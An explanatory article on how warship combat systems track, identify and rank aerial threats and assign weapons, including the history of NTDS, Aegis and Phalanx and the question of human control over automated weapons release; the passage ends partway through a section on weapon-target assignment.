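# Automated Decision Support and Weapons Release in Naval Combat: How It Works, Human Oversight and Accountability

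## How a warship defends itself and why time is short

Warships use computers to work out what is approaching them and how to respond. The software combines reports from radars and other sensors, keeps a running estimate of each object's position, speed and identity (a track), ranks the tracks by danger and recommends a weapon against the most dangerous. This is decision support, and a person must still act before the weapon fires. With some settings, the software also fires the weapon. The ship, or one gun on it, is then an autonomous weapon, meaning one that picks its target and fires with no further human act. Navies have had both kinds of system at sea since 1980 at the latest, and they wanted them mainly because anti-ship missiles leave a crew very little time to respond.

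A radar echo does not by itself show whether an object is a missile or an aircraft with people aboard, so the system that saves a ship's crew from a missile can also kill a planeload of passengers. Navies, lawyers and engineers still disagree about how much of the decision to fire a person really makes, and who is accountable when that decision is wrong.

### Layers of defence

The attack may be a single missile from a coastal battery, a flight of aircraft, a group of cheap drones, or several of these at once. No weapon suits all of them and none hits every time, so a warship uses several in layers. Long-range missiles (and fighters, if an aircraft carrier is near) form the outermost layer, and their best target is often the aircraft that carries the missile. That preference dates from April 1945, when a Japanese Ohka, a rocket-boosted glide bomb with a pilot inside, broke the back of the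 destroyer *Mannert L. Abele*. The Allies concluded that the surest defence was to shoot down the bomber before it released the Ohka, according to *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a first-hand history by Boslaugh, a retired captain who worked on the US Navy's first shipboard computer system.

If a threat gets past the long-range missiles, the ship uses shorter-range missiles, then guns, and finally a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun or short-range missile launcher that can fire automatically. The American system is the Phalanx gun, which the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes as an inner layer against threats that have penetrated the fleet's other defences. Alongside these weapons, the ship uses jammers, which confuse the attacker's radar, and decoys, such as clouds of radar-reflecting strips called chaff, which give the missile a false target. The U.S. Navy's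 *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists the Standard and Evolved SeaSparrow missiles, Phalanx, an electronic warfare suite and Nulka decoys for a modernised destroyer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why warships use layered defences. If each of three layers stops 70 per cent of the missiles that reach it, a single missile has a 2.7 per cent chance of getting through all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Ten missiles have about a 24 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit (1 − 0.973¹⁰), if every layer can deal with all ten at full strength. A saturation attack is meant to prevent this by sending more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. Often they don't, because several weapons may rely on the same track, and an error in it affects them all.

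### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship's own radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance follows from Pythagoras. Take an antenna at height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*. The line from the antenna that just grazes the surface touches it at a distance *d*, where *d*² = (*R* + *h*)² − *R*² = 2*Rh* + *h*². Since *h* is tiny beside *R*, *d* is very nearly √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by pretending that the earth's radius is a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, that gives *d* ≈ 4.12√*h*. The target has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add:

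radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height in m + √target height in m)

For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 31 seconds.

Raising the antenna adds little warning time, because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. At 40 m the horizon moves out to 35.3 km, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and about 8 against the faster, but a heavy radar mounted high makes the ship less stable. By contrast, a target flying at 5,000 m comes into view at about 310 km and, at 250 m/s, takes more than twenty minutes to arrive. These figures are upper limits for the ship's own radar, since a small drone or a rough sea may delay detection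 until the target is well inside the horizon. Another ship, or better still an aircraft, can detect targets beyond the ship's horizon and send their tracks by tactical data link, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and their own positions.

Only part of the time between detecting a possible threat and deciding to fire is available for the captain to think. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than one minute of that to decide, according to an endorsement to Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. His crew spent the rest working out what the aircraft was, while the ship was also fighting small boats.

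### The combat information centre

The people who have to act in that time work in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew watches the sensor data and controls the weapons. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated sheet for junior officers, divides the room's work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. The inputs include radar, sonar, intercepted radio and radar emissions, lookouts, intelligence reports and the weather forecast.

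The captain has the authority to fire within the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and how a force may fire. Because the captain can't always be in the room or attend to everything in it, a tactical action officer stands in. The captain designates this officer in writing and, according to the training sheet, usually grants weapons release authority as well. A ship's weapons coordinator then passes the firing orders to the gun and missile teams, by voice or electronically. The captain or the tactical action officer also orders jamming and chaff, and the electronic warfare team carries out those orders. A more junior watch officer runs the room during peacetime steaming, but the tactical action officer takes charge of it in wartime. Other navies use other titles.

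One or two people may order a shot, but they rely on information from the operators who detect and track contacts, the one who enters identities, and the supervisor who interprets emissions. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that *Vincennes* had about 35 people in the room and that they were young. A former commander of a similar ship told the newspaper that the sailor on the main radar is typically 21 and the tactical action officer about 27.

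### How computers came aboard

Until the 1950s these crews did all of it by hand. Sailors plotted radar blips from a screen, worked out course and speed from successive marks, and wrote the results in grease pencil on edge-lit plexiglass. They wrote in mirror image so that officers on the other side could read the results. Each ship in a force took one wedge of the sky and reported its tracks to the others by voice radio. Boslaugh judges that this worked reasonably well even in the great air battles of the Pacific war, though massed kamikaze attacks came close to overwhelming it. But jets flew almost twice as fast as wartime aircraft, and secret exercises in the early 1950s convinced the US Navy that its surface ships could not cope with a massed Soviet attack.

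Mechanical and then vacuum-tube analog computers proved too unreliable, so the navy turned to digital machines, which its codebreakers had been using in secret. Boslaugh, in *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, dates the go-ahead for the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) to April 1956. The system brought radar, sonar and communications data together on one set of displays and began operating in the early 1960s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*.

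In 1962, some of the officers due to command the new ships came to the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) project office and said that no computer was going to tell them what to do, let alone fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. The office assured them that NTDS was an aid to judgement and would never fire a weapon on its own.

Even so, the computer took on more of the work of firing missiles. At first NTDS only passed targets to separate consoles, where other sailors assigned and fired the missiles. In May 1960 the project's officers had already proposed merging the two systems to save weight and crew and to gain a few seconds. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* lists the tasks the software had to take over, which included calculating whether, where and when a missile could reach a target, running the engagement logic, checking continuously for unsafe conditions, and assessing the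 result. The panel for loading launchers and firing missiles became part of the NTDS equipment, though a person still operated it. The change still alarmed people, and legend has it that one veteran weapons engineer filed for retirement when he heard of it.

The US Navy began to press for much shorter reaction times after Soviet-built missiles from Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in October 1967. The result was Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful electronically steered radar to computers that control the ship's weapons. The first Aegis ship, USS *Ticonderoga*, joined the fleet in 1983. During development, the Aegis and NTDS offices disagreed about how to handle low, fast targets that might hit within seconds of detection. The Aegis office wanted to send these targets straight to fire control, the equipment that aims the weapons, bypassing the software that assesses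 threats and selects weapons. The NTDS office replied that this software needed only milliseconds. Boslaugh's *Legacy of NTDS* reports that the navy ended the dispute by absorbing the NTDS functions into Aegis. The NTDS office had the better case on the arithmetic, since even a tenth of a second is about a third of one per cent of a 31-second approach. Sensors and people take up far more of that time than the software does.

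Phalanx went further than either. The navy tested it at sea in 1977 and first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS *Coral Sea*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists search, threat evaluation, firing and the decision to cease fire among the functions the gun performs automatically. The gun can work without the ship's other systems, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that it can be overridden manually. Machines that find, select and shoot at targets have therefore been at sea for decades.

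It did not need machine learning either. Systems of this generation mostly follow rules that engineers wrote down. An invented example is: "If a track is closing faster than 200 m/s, will pass within 500 m of the ship and is not marked friendly, engage it." A learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead, so nobody can read its rule off the page. People now call both "AI", which confuses much of the debate. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), written for the navy, discusses Aegis and AI. The specific use it describes is in radar processing, where machine learning helps to separate possible threats, including drones, from background noise, which is very different from a learned model deciding to fire.

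### From detection to firing, and from advice to action

Whatever the software, an engagement runs through the same chain of steps.

1. Detect: a sensor picks up an echo or an emission that stands out from the noise.
2. Track: the computer links successive detections into one track and estimates its course and speed.
3. Identify: the crew or the software labels the track friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. One clue is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code.
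4. Evaluate: the software estimates how dangerous the track is and ranks it against the others.
5. Assign: the crew or the software chooses a weapon and a moment.
6. Fire.
7. Assess: the sensors show whether the target is still coming, and if it is, the ship needs another shot.

Delay matters most in the last step. Suppose a ship launches an interceptor 20 seconds after first detecting a missile at 27.6 km, the interceptor flies at 900 m/s from launch, and the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether it hit (all figures are invented). The interceptor meets the 300 m/s missile 16 km from the ship. If it misses, a second one can meet the missile at 11 km, with time for more after that. The interceptor meets the 900 m/s missile less than 5 km from the ship, and by the time the crew knows it missed, the missile is about 300 m away, so an equally quick crew gets only one try.

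At almost any point in the chain, the software can either display its result or act on it. In Watermolen's account of Aegis, operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception, but the calculation doesn't depend on this division of work. For example, a program might output "track 12, short-range missile, launch in four seconds". This is a recommendation if it goes to a screen, but it fires the missile if it goes to the launcher. The program may be identical in both cases, and a crew can choose between them beforehand with a doctrine statement, an if-then rule that the combat system applies to tracks.

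Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis* that in theory the system could always have run fully autonomously, and that how far it does so depends on the crew and their trust in it. His company sells the system, and "in theory" leaves open how well it would perform that way. Still, he rightly places the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon in how the ship is set up, not in how clever the software is.

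A practical test for telling decision support from an autonomous weapon at a given moment is whether the ship would fire if nobody did anything. If it would, the weapon is autonomous. Calabrese also described command by negation, in which the system proceeds unless an operator objects. By this test it counts as autonomous, even though a person is watching.

The test covers only the sixth step, though. A tactical action officer who must personally approve every shot may still be working from a track, a suggested identity and a ranking that software produced, with half a minute to question them.

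## How sensor data become identified tracks

Before the software can rank a threat, it has to link radar echoes into a track and assign that track an identity. Both steps can go wrong, and a tracking error carries over into the identity.

### Predicting and correcting

To track an object, the software usually uses a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman developed at a research institute in Baltimore, according to *The Kalman Filter*. The filter predicts where the object will be from earlier detections, compares the prediction with the new detection, and corrects the prediction by an amount that depends on how uncertain each is. This lets the track follow turns that a forecast alone would miss, without jumping at each radar error.

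In a one-dimensional example, the filter estimates only the range to a single missile (all figures are invented). It keeps two numbers, the estimated range *x* and its variance *P*, which is the square of the typical error. Suppose *x* is 20,000 m and *P* is 1,600 m², a typical error of 40 m. The missile closes at 300 m/s and the radar measures the range again after two seconds, so the filter predicts 19,400 m. The missile may have changed speed in the meantime, so the filter adds, say, 2,000 m² to the variance, which raises *P* to 3,600 m² and the typical error to 60 m.

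The radar now measures a range *z* of 19,300 m. Its own typical error is 30 m, a variance *R* of 900 m². The filter works out a weight, the Kalman gain, and moves the prediction that fraction of the way towards the detection:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 3,600 / 4,500 = 0.8

new *x* = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*) = 19,400 + 0.8 × (−100) = 19,320 m

new *P* = (1 − *K*)*P* = 0.2 × 3,600 = 720 m²

The typical error is now about 27 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar measurement alone. A poorer radar with a variance of 10,800 m² would give a gain of 0.25 and an estimate of 19,375 m. The filter repeats this cycle with each radar look. If the radar fails to detect the missile on the next three looks, the filter can only predict, and the variance grows by 2,000 m² each time, reaching 6,720 m², a typical error of 82 m.

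Working trackers do this in three dimensions and also estimate speed, using matrices instead of single numbers. *Stone Soup* (2025), which compares trackers on simulated flights and recorded aircraft positions, still uses two extensions of the Kalman filter, alongside a third method. Koks and Challa, in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer Data Fusion*, derive the Kalman filter from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In their derivation, the prediction is the starting belief and the detection is the new evidence.

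The simplest form of sensor fusion repeats the same correction with another sensor's data. If an equally accurate radar on a second ship measures the same missile at the same moment, the variance falls from 720 to 400 m² and the typical error falls to 20 m.

But the formula for the new *P* does not contain *z*. The filter would have produced the same 27 m even if the detection had been a kilometre from the prediction, because it calculates its error figure from engineers' assumptions about the radar and the target, not from how well the data agree. If the second ship has misjudged its own position by 500 m, its measurement shifts the fused track about 220 m in the wrong direction, while the stated error falls to 20 m.

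### Which detection belongs to which track

All of this assumes that the detection came from the object being tracked. Deciding which object a detection came from is called data association. The software usually starts by defining a region around each prediction, called a gate, where a detection would be plausible. In the example above, the gap between prediction and detection should typically be about 67 m (the square root of 3,600 + 900), so a gap of 100 m is not unusual, but a gap of 1,000 m almost certainly means the detection came from another object. A detection outside every gate may start a new track. The software drops a track that goes too long without a detection.

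Gates overlap when aircraft fly close together. Suppose two tracks have predicted ranges of 10.0 and 10.6 km, and new detections appear at 10.5 and 11.2 km. Matching the closest pair first assigns the 10.5 km detection to the 10.6 km track, which leaves the 10.0 km track with a detection 1.2 km away. The other pairing has gaps of 0.5 and 0.6 km. If the errors follow bell curves of the same width, the pairing with the smaller sum of squared gaps is more likely. That sum is 1.45 for the first pairing and 0.61 for the second. A good tracker therefore compares whole sets of pairings, and some trackers keep several sets until later detections resolve the ambiguity. The most likely pairing can still be wrong, in which case two tracks may swap aircraft.

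A swap damages identity much more than position. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military attempt to define a good shared air picture, treats a track as a set of data filed under a track number. After a swap, the screen still shows an aircraft at each position, but each aircraft now has the other's number and therefore the other's identity and history.

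Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, considers the worst case, in which a hostile aircraft and a civilian one cross. He argues that the software must then stop identifying either track as one or the other and attach the mixed identity to both. If later evidence shows that one aircraft is the civilian, the software can deduce that the other is hostile, which saves the crew time. This deduction is valid only if the same two aircraft entered and left the crossing and no third one was nearby. Farrell also considers late evidence, such as a photograph taken before the crossing that reaches the ship after it. A crew who don't know that the tracks have become confused will attach the photograph to the wrong aircraft with complete confidence.

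### When several ships share tracks

Tracks received by data link contain other ships' errors. Each ship calculates a target's position from estimates of its own position and the direction its radar is pointing. An error of one degree in direction shifts a target at 100 km by about 1.7 km. Two ships' reports of one aircraft may then be too far apart to match, so the screen shows two aircraft. Widening the gates to prevent this may merge two real aircraft into one track.

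Two ships can reduce mismatches between their tracks by comparing the tracks of objects both can see and correcting for the difference. Navies call this gridlock. Thomas and colleagues (2001) describe how engineers integrated gridlock with the US Ship Self-Defense System, a combat system connected to a network that carries sensor measurements as well as finished tracks.

A delayed track report gives an aircraft's old position. An aircraft at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, so the receiving ship has to project the report forward. If the aircraft has turned in the meantime, the projected position will be wrong, and the ship's own radar may start a second track at the aircraft's actual position. When the software later resolves the duplicate, it drops one of the track numbers, and information filed under that number can be lost.

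The task force proposed ways to measure these faults. One is the average number of tracks per tracked object, which is 1 in a perfect picture and 1.2 if 10 aircraft have 12 tracks. Others are the share of tracks that correspond to no real object, how often track numbers change, the share of tracked objects that have an identity, and the share identified correctly. Most of these measures require knowing where every aircraft was. A simulation can provide that information, but a live exercise may not, because when uncontrolled airliners are present, it can be impossible to tell a spurious track from a real aircraft.

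A crew at sea has no such answer sheet, but ships can check whether they all hold the same track number, position and identity for an object, which the task force calls commonality. Comparing tracks exposes some errors, because ships that disagree about an aircraft can't all be right, but it doesn't expose a wrong identity that the ships have copied from each other.

### The evidence for an identity

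No sensor measures hostility. The crew and the software infer it from clues that are each weak in their own way.

A friendly IFF reply is good evidence of a friend. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, a neutral without a working transponder, or a friend whose equipment has failed. The flight profile (speed, height, and whether the aircraft is climbing or descending) can suggest an attack run or an airliner on its route, but it comes from the tracker, so a tracking error produces false evidence of intent. Radar emissions may reveal the type of aircraft, though several countries may fly the same type. Air corridors prescribe routes, heights and speeds for friendly aircraft, and they help with identification only if friendly aircraft follow them and enemy aircraft do not.

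Friendly units also report their own positions over the tactical data link. The software must match each report to a radar track, and a wrong match can give a hostile aircraft a friendly label or leave a friendly one without it. In *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, Bodenmüller (2018) adds a source for surface ships, the civilian Automatic Identification System, in which a ship broadcasts a number that shows where it is registered. He cautions that the broadcast may be false or the crew may have set up the equipment badly.

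A clue is useful to the extent that it occurs more often with one kind of aircraft than with the other. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) illustrates this with arbitrary figures, some of which appear here with the ratios worked out.

| Indication | Among friends | Among hostiles | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly IFF reply | 60% | 10% | Friend, 6 to 1 |
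| No IFF reply | 40% | 90% | Hostile, 2.25 to 1 |
| Keeps to air corridor rules | 60% | 20% | Friend, 3 to 1 |
| Breaks air corridor rules | 20% | 50% | Hostile, 2.5 to 1 |
| "Friend" on the data network | 70% | 5% | Friend, 14 to 1 |
| "Hostile" on the data network | 5% | 20% | Hostile, 4 to 1 |

The oldest way to combine such clues is to apply a rule. Ralston's example allows an engagement only if visual identification or automatic target recognition indicates that the target is hostile, and neither IFF nor the data network indicates that it is friendly. A crew can learn such a rule, check it and predict its result, which is very useful when time is short.

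Nobody can tell from the wording, however, how often the rule will be wrong. Ralston's four sources have 54 possible combinations of readings (2 × 3 × 3 × 3), and a rule has to label each combination hostile or not. That makes 2⁵⁴ possible rules, about 18 million billion. He shows that only 55 of them are worth considering. These rules rank the combinations by how strongly each favours "hostile" and label everything above a cutoff hostile, with one rule for each possible cutoff. For any of these rules, no alternative catches more hostiles without also labelling more friends hostile. The best cutoff depends on how common hostiles are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and a fixed verbal rule doesn't adjust for either.

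### The silent contact

Bayes' rule does take account of how common hostiles are. Suppose 1,000 aircraft return towards a ship and 2 per cent of them are hostile. A hostile never gives a friendly reply in this example, so all 20 hostiles are silent. Of the 980 friends, 5 per cent fail to reply, which makes another 49 silent aircraft. A silent contact is therefore hostile with a probability of 20 in 69, or 29 per cent. In symbols:

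P(hostile given silent) = (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29

Now let faulty equipment silence 40 per cent of friends.

| Of 1,000 contacts | 5% of friends silent | 40% of friends silent |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hostiles | 20 | 20 |
| Silent friends | 49 | 392 |
| Chance that a silent contact is hostile | 29% | 5% |

The aircraft looks the same on the screen, but its silence is now weaker evidence that it is hostile, because many more friendly aircraft are silent too. The odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 49. Silence multiplies those odds by 20 (100 per cent divided by 5) when the equipment works, but by only 2.5 when it doesn't. A crew who don't know about the fault therefore treat silence as eight times stronger evidence than it is.

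They might notice the fault if somebody counted the silent aircraft. Among twenty returning aircraft, they should expect one or two to be silent if the equipment is working, and about eight if it has the fault. Neither the first silent aircraft of the day nor a display that shows one contact at a time would reveal the fault.

Repeating the interrogation adds less evidence than it seems to. If the crew interrogate the aircraft three times and treat each silence as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 20 three times and arrive at 99.4 per cent. But if friends fail to reply because their transponders are dead, the second and third silences add nothing and the correct figure is still 29 per cent. Ralston describes a similar error that is harder to spot. An identity on the data network may itself rest on an earlier IFF attempt, so a ship that combines it with its own IFF reading may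 be counting one fact twice. Independent sources do improve identification. In Ralston's example, adding three mediocre ones cuts the share of friends wrongly called hostile from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while the system still recognises half of the hostiles.

The proportion of contacts that are hostile matters as much as the sensors. If it were 20 per cent instead of 2, silence from equipment in good condition would mean an 83 per cent chance that the contact was hostile. Ralston found that when 99 per cent of contacts are friends, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, no combination of readings from his four sources justifies the label "hostile", given the costs he assumed. Intelligence staff have to estimate the proportion, and somebody also has to supply sensor performance figures such as the 5 per cent used here. Ralston thought accurate performance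 figures were the most critical input and probably the hardest to obtain, and suggested a panel of experts as a stopgap. A learned classifier can estimate such figures from examples, but somebody then has to test it.

### Two ways to treat ignorance

When nobody knows how many contacts are hostile, a common Bayesian approach is for the software to assume that a contact is equally likely to be friend or hostile, at 50 per cent each. A crew who had counted a thousand contacts and found 500 of them hostile would use the same figure, so the number alone doesn't show whether it is a well-founded estimate or reflects no information at all.

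Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that is evenly balanced between friend and hostile. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities, so a source can assign part of its mass to the set {friend, hostile} without committing to either. A hypothesis's belief is the mass that specifically supports it, and its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it. With no information, "hostile" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

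Suppose intercepted emissions put 0.5 on hostile and leave 0.5 uncommitted, while the flight profile puts 0.4 on friend and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of masses and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

- hostile with uncommitted: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to hostile
- uncommitted with friend: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to friend
- uncommitted with uncommitted: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 stays uncommitted
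- hostile with friend: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is conflict, because nothing can be both

The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.8. That leaves 0.375 on hostile, 0.25 on friend and 0.375 uncommitted, so "hostile" has a belief of 0.375 and a plausibility of 0.75. An operator can see from the wide gap between these two values that much of the evidence does not yet favor either identity.

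To reach a decision, most methods convert the masses back into probabilities. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence report, includes a common conversion that splits the uncommitted mass equally. In this example it gives a 56 per cent probability of hostile, but it reintroduces the even split that the theory was meant to avoid. A crew using the theory must also still take account of what they already know. If they know that 2 per cent of contacts are hostile and add that as another source, the same combination rule lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent.

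Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when sources conflict. In an example by Zadeh, which Farrell retells, one doctor attributes a headache to migraine with 99 per cent confidence and to a stroke with 1 per cent. Another gives 99 per cent to allergies and 1 per cent to a stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule treats it as certain. Farrell prefers a variant, the transferable belief model, which preserves the conflict by giving 0.01 per cent to stroke and 99.99 per cent to "none of these". In a combat information centre, that result would be a useful warning, although the conflict could also arise because one of the sources is wrong or its evidence belongs to another track.

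Bayes' rule gives the same absurd answer if the modeller is equally careless. The modeller can avoid this by including "something else" among the hypotheses and allowing for the chance that each source is mistaken. This makes the dispute between the two schools much less important. The greater danger is a closed list of types, and the Australian report warns that treating an incomplete list as complete could lead a system to declare a friend hostile. Dempster-Shafer theory makes doubt easier to express, but fifteen types of aircraft have 32,768 possible subsets, each of which could carry mass, and some statisticians still contest what a belief mass means.

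### What one symbol can cover

Naval systems already use a standardised Bayesian process, which Bodenmüller, who works for Airbus, describes and extends. The software turns each source's reading into likelihoods, multiplies them together and applies the expected mix of forces in the area. The result is a probability for each kind of object. A table of losses, which states how bad each mistake would be, then converts the probabilities into one recommended label: unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. (Whether the crew should fire is a further question.)

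Converting the evidence into a label loses much of the detail. In Ralston's example, the label "unknown, assume enemy" covers contacts whose evidence favours hostile by between 6.3 to 1 and 81 to 1. If there are nine friends for every hostile, the probability that such a contact is hostile ranges from 41 to 90 per cent. His "friend" label covers contacts with up to a 9 per cent chance of being hostile.

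A track's label can also change without new evidence. Bodenmüller's process switches to a different loss table when the alert state goes from peace to tension, so an aircraft with the same readings may go from unknown to suspect. That is a reasonable precaution, but an operator who sees the symbol change may think a sensor has picked up something new.

Bodenmüller notes that data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identity, so the receiving ship can't judge the evidence behind it. A captain who receives "suspect" from another ship doesn't know whether the other crew saw the aircraft take off from an enemy base or merely got no answer from its transponder. Bodenmüller would rather have ships exchange the likelihoods behind the identity.

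Printing a probability beside the symbol would not be enough. Suppose the crew in the earlier example think there is a one in ten chance that the equipment is faulty. Allowing for both possibilities, the silent contact has a 19 per cent chance of being hostile. That figure is correct for what they know, but it hides how useful it would be to check the equipment. The chance would rise to 29 per cent if the equipment were working and fall to 5 per cent if it were faulty. A display reading "no IFF reply, equipment unchecked" would be more informative.

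Designers can show the operator more than a bare symbol. Bodenmüller's software alerts the operator when sources contradict each other or the expected mix of forces. Farrell's software gives an identity only as precisely as the evidence allows, so a fighter of doubtful type appears simply as an aircraft. Every addition takes time to read, however, and a crew with thirty seconds may look only at the symbol. The software that ranks the threats may also receive only the label. Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, observe that each function in an engagement can inherit uncertainty from the one before and add its own. A function that receives only the label cannot allow for that uncertainty.

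## How threats are ranked and weapons assigned

Once the tracks are identified, two tasks remain before firing. Threat evaluation ranks the tracks by danger, and weapon assignment matches weapons to them. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes the first task as poorly defined and the second as well documented. The review concerns land-based air defence, but the contrast also holds at sea, because ranking threats means guessing what other people intend.

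### Scoring a threat

Some of the inputs come straight from the track. One is the closest point of approach, where the contact will pass nearest to the ship if both keep their course and speed. If *r* is the contact's position relative to the ship and *v* its relative velocity (both vectors), the contact gets there after a time

*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|²

and its distance from the ship is then the length of *r* + *vt*. For example, a contact 20 km east and 5 km north of the ship, flying due west at 250 m/s relative to it, will pass 5 km to the north in 80 seconds. An error of three degrees in the estimated course changes the passing distance by about a kilometre.

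Another input is time to impact, calculated as distance divided by speed. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026) use this formula in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* and state that it assumes the contact is flying straight at the defended object at constant speed. For the aircraft in the example, the formula gives 82 seconds, even though the aircraft's present course would not lead to an impact.

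Roux and van Vuuren divide the evidence about a contact into capability (what it could do to the ship) and intent (whether it will try). Capability depends on the contact's weapons and sensors, the size of its formation and how close it is. Evidence of intent includes speed, heading, height, pattern of movement, attempts to avoid detection, and emissions from a radar used to aim weapons. Intent is much harder to judge, partly because the evidence may be spread over hours and hundreds of kilometres, and partly because nobody has a good model of what a particular pilot is thinking.

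A program can use a contact's motion as a proxy for its intent. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) assigns a contact a higher intent value for a defended site if it is heading there and will arrive sooner. An airliner whose route passes over a ship would also score highly on that measure.

The software then combines the inputs into one score, often by giving each a value from 0 to 1, multiplying it by a weight and adding the results. The table shows three invented tracks scored with two sets of weights. The first set is 0.4 for time left and 0.2 for each of the other inputs. The second is 0.5 for capability, 0.1 for time left and 0.2 for each of the other two.

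| Track | Time left | Course | Capability | Intent | Score with weight on time | Score with weight on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, close | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Missile-carrying aircraft, distant | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Airliner, not yet identified | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The drone ranks first with one set of weights and the aircraft with the other, though the threats are the same. Either ranking is defensible. The drone will arrive sooner, but the aircraft can do more damage and may launch its missiles while still far away.

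The airliner is on the list because, in Roux and van Vuuren's scheme, threat evaluation covers every aircraft that another part of the system has labelled hostile, near hostile or unknown. Its score of 0.44 is not the probability that it will attack. If the other two tracks disappear, it moves to the top of the list with the same score. Because the inputs are added, time, course and capability can make up for an intent value close to zero. Multiplying capability by intent would prevent this and give the airliner only 0.05. But intent is the input that the software estimates worst, and one wrong estimate could then put a real attacker at the bottom of the list.

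### The assignment problem

The standard way to choose weapons goes back to Manne, who formulated the problem in 1958. The software looks for the plan that leaves the smallest expected loss:

minimise Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

- *V*ᵢ is the value of threat *i*, meaning the loss if it gets through.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the kill probability, the chance that one shot from weapon *j* destroys threat *i*.
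- *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of shots from weapon *j* at threat *i*. It must be a whole number, and the plan can't use more shots than each weapon has.
- Πⱼ means "multiply over all weapons" and Σᵢ means "add over all threats".

One shot misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *x* independent shots all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*x*. The formula multiplies this probability by the threat's value and adds up the results for all threats.

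Suppose a ship has three identical interceptors to use against two threats, A, valued at 10, and B, valued at 6. Each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7.

| Shots at A | Shots at B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 6 = 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 6 × 0.027 = 10.16 |

The best plan sends two interceptors at A and one at B. The first shot at A cuts the expected loss by 7, the first at B by 4.2 and the second at A by 2.1. Firing all three at A, the most dangerous threat, does badly because the third shot would cut the expected loss by only 0.63.

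The best assignment depends on the navy's goal. *Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (Arslan, 2024) compares several goals, including the chance that nothing gets through, the hit probability of the most dangerous single threat, and the total weighted by value. In the example, the two middle plans both leave a 63.7 per cent chance that neither threat gets through, and in both, the threat more likely to get through has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Only the weighted total differs between them, so the preference for defending against A comes entirely from the values 10 and 6.

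Arslan's thesis adds constraints that matter on a real ship. A weapon may need a sensor to guide it, the ship's own structure blocks some directions, and the time needed to switch targets depends on the order in which the ship engages them. Turning the ship changes which weapons can fire and how large the ship looks to a radar.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

When all the interceptors are identical, the software can find the best possible plan by assigning each one in turn to the threat where it saves the most. This greedy method can fail to find the best plan when the weapons differ.

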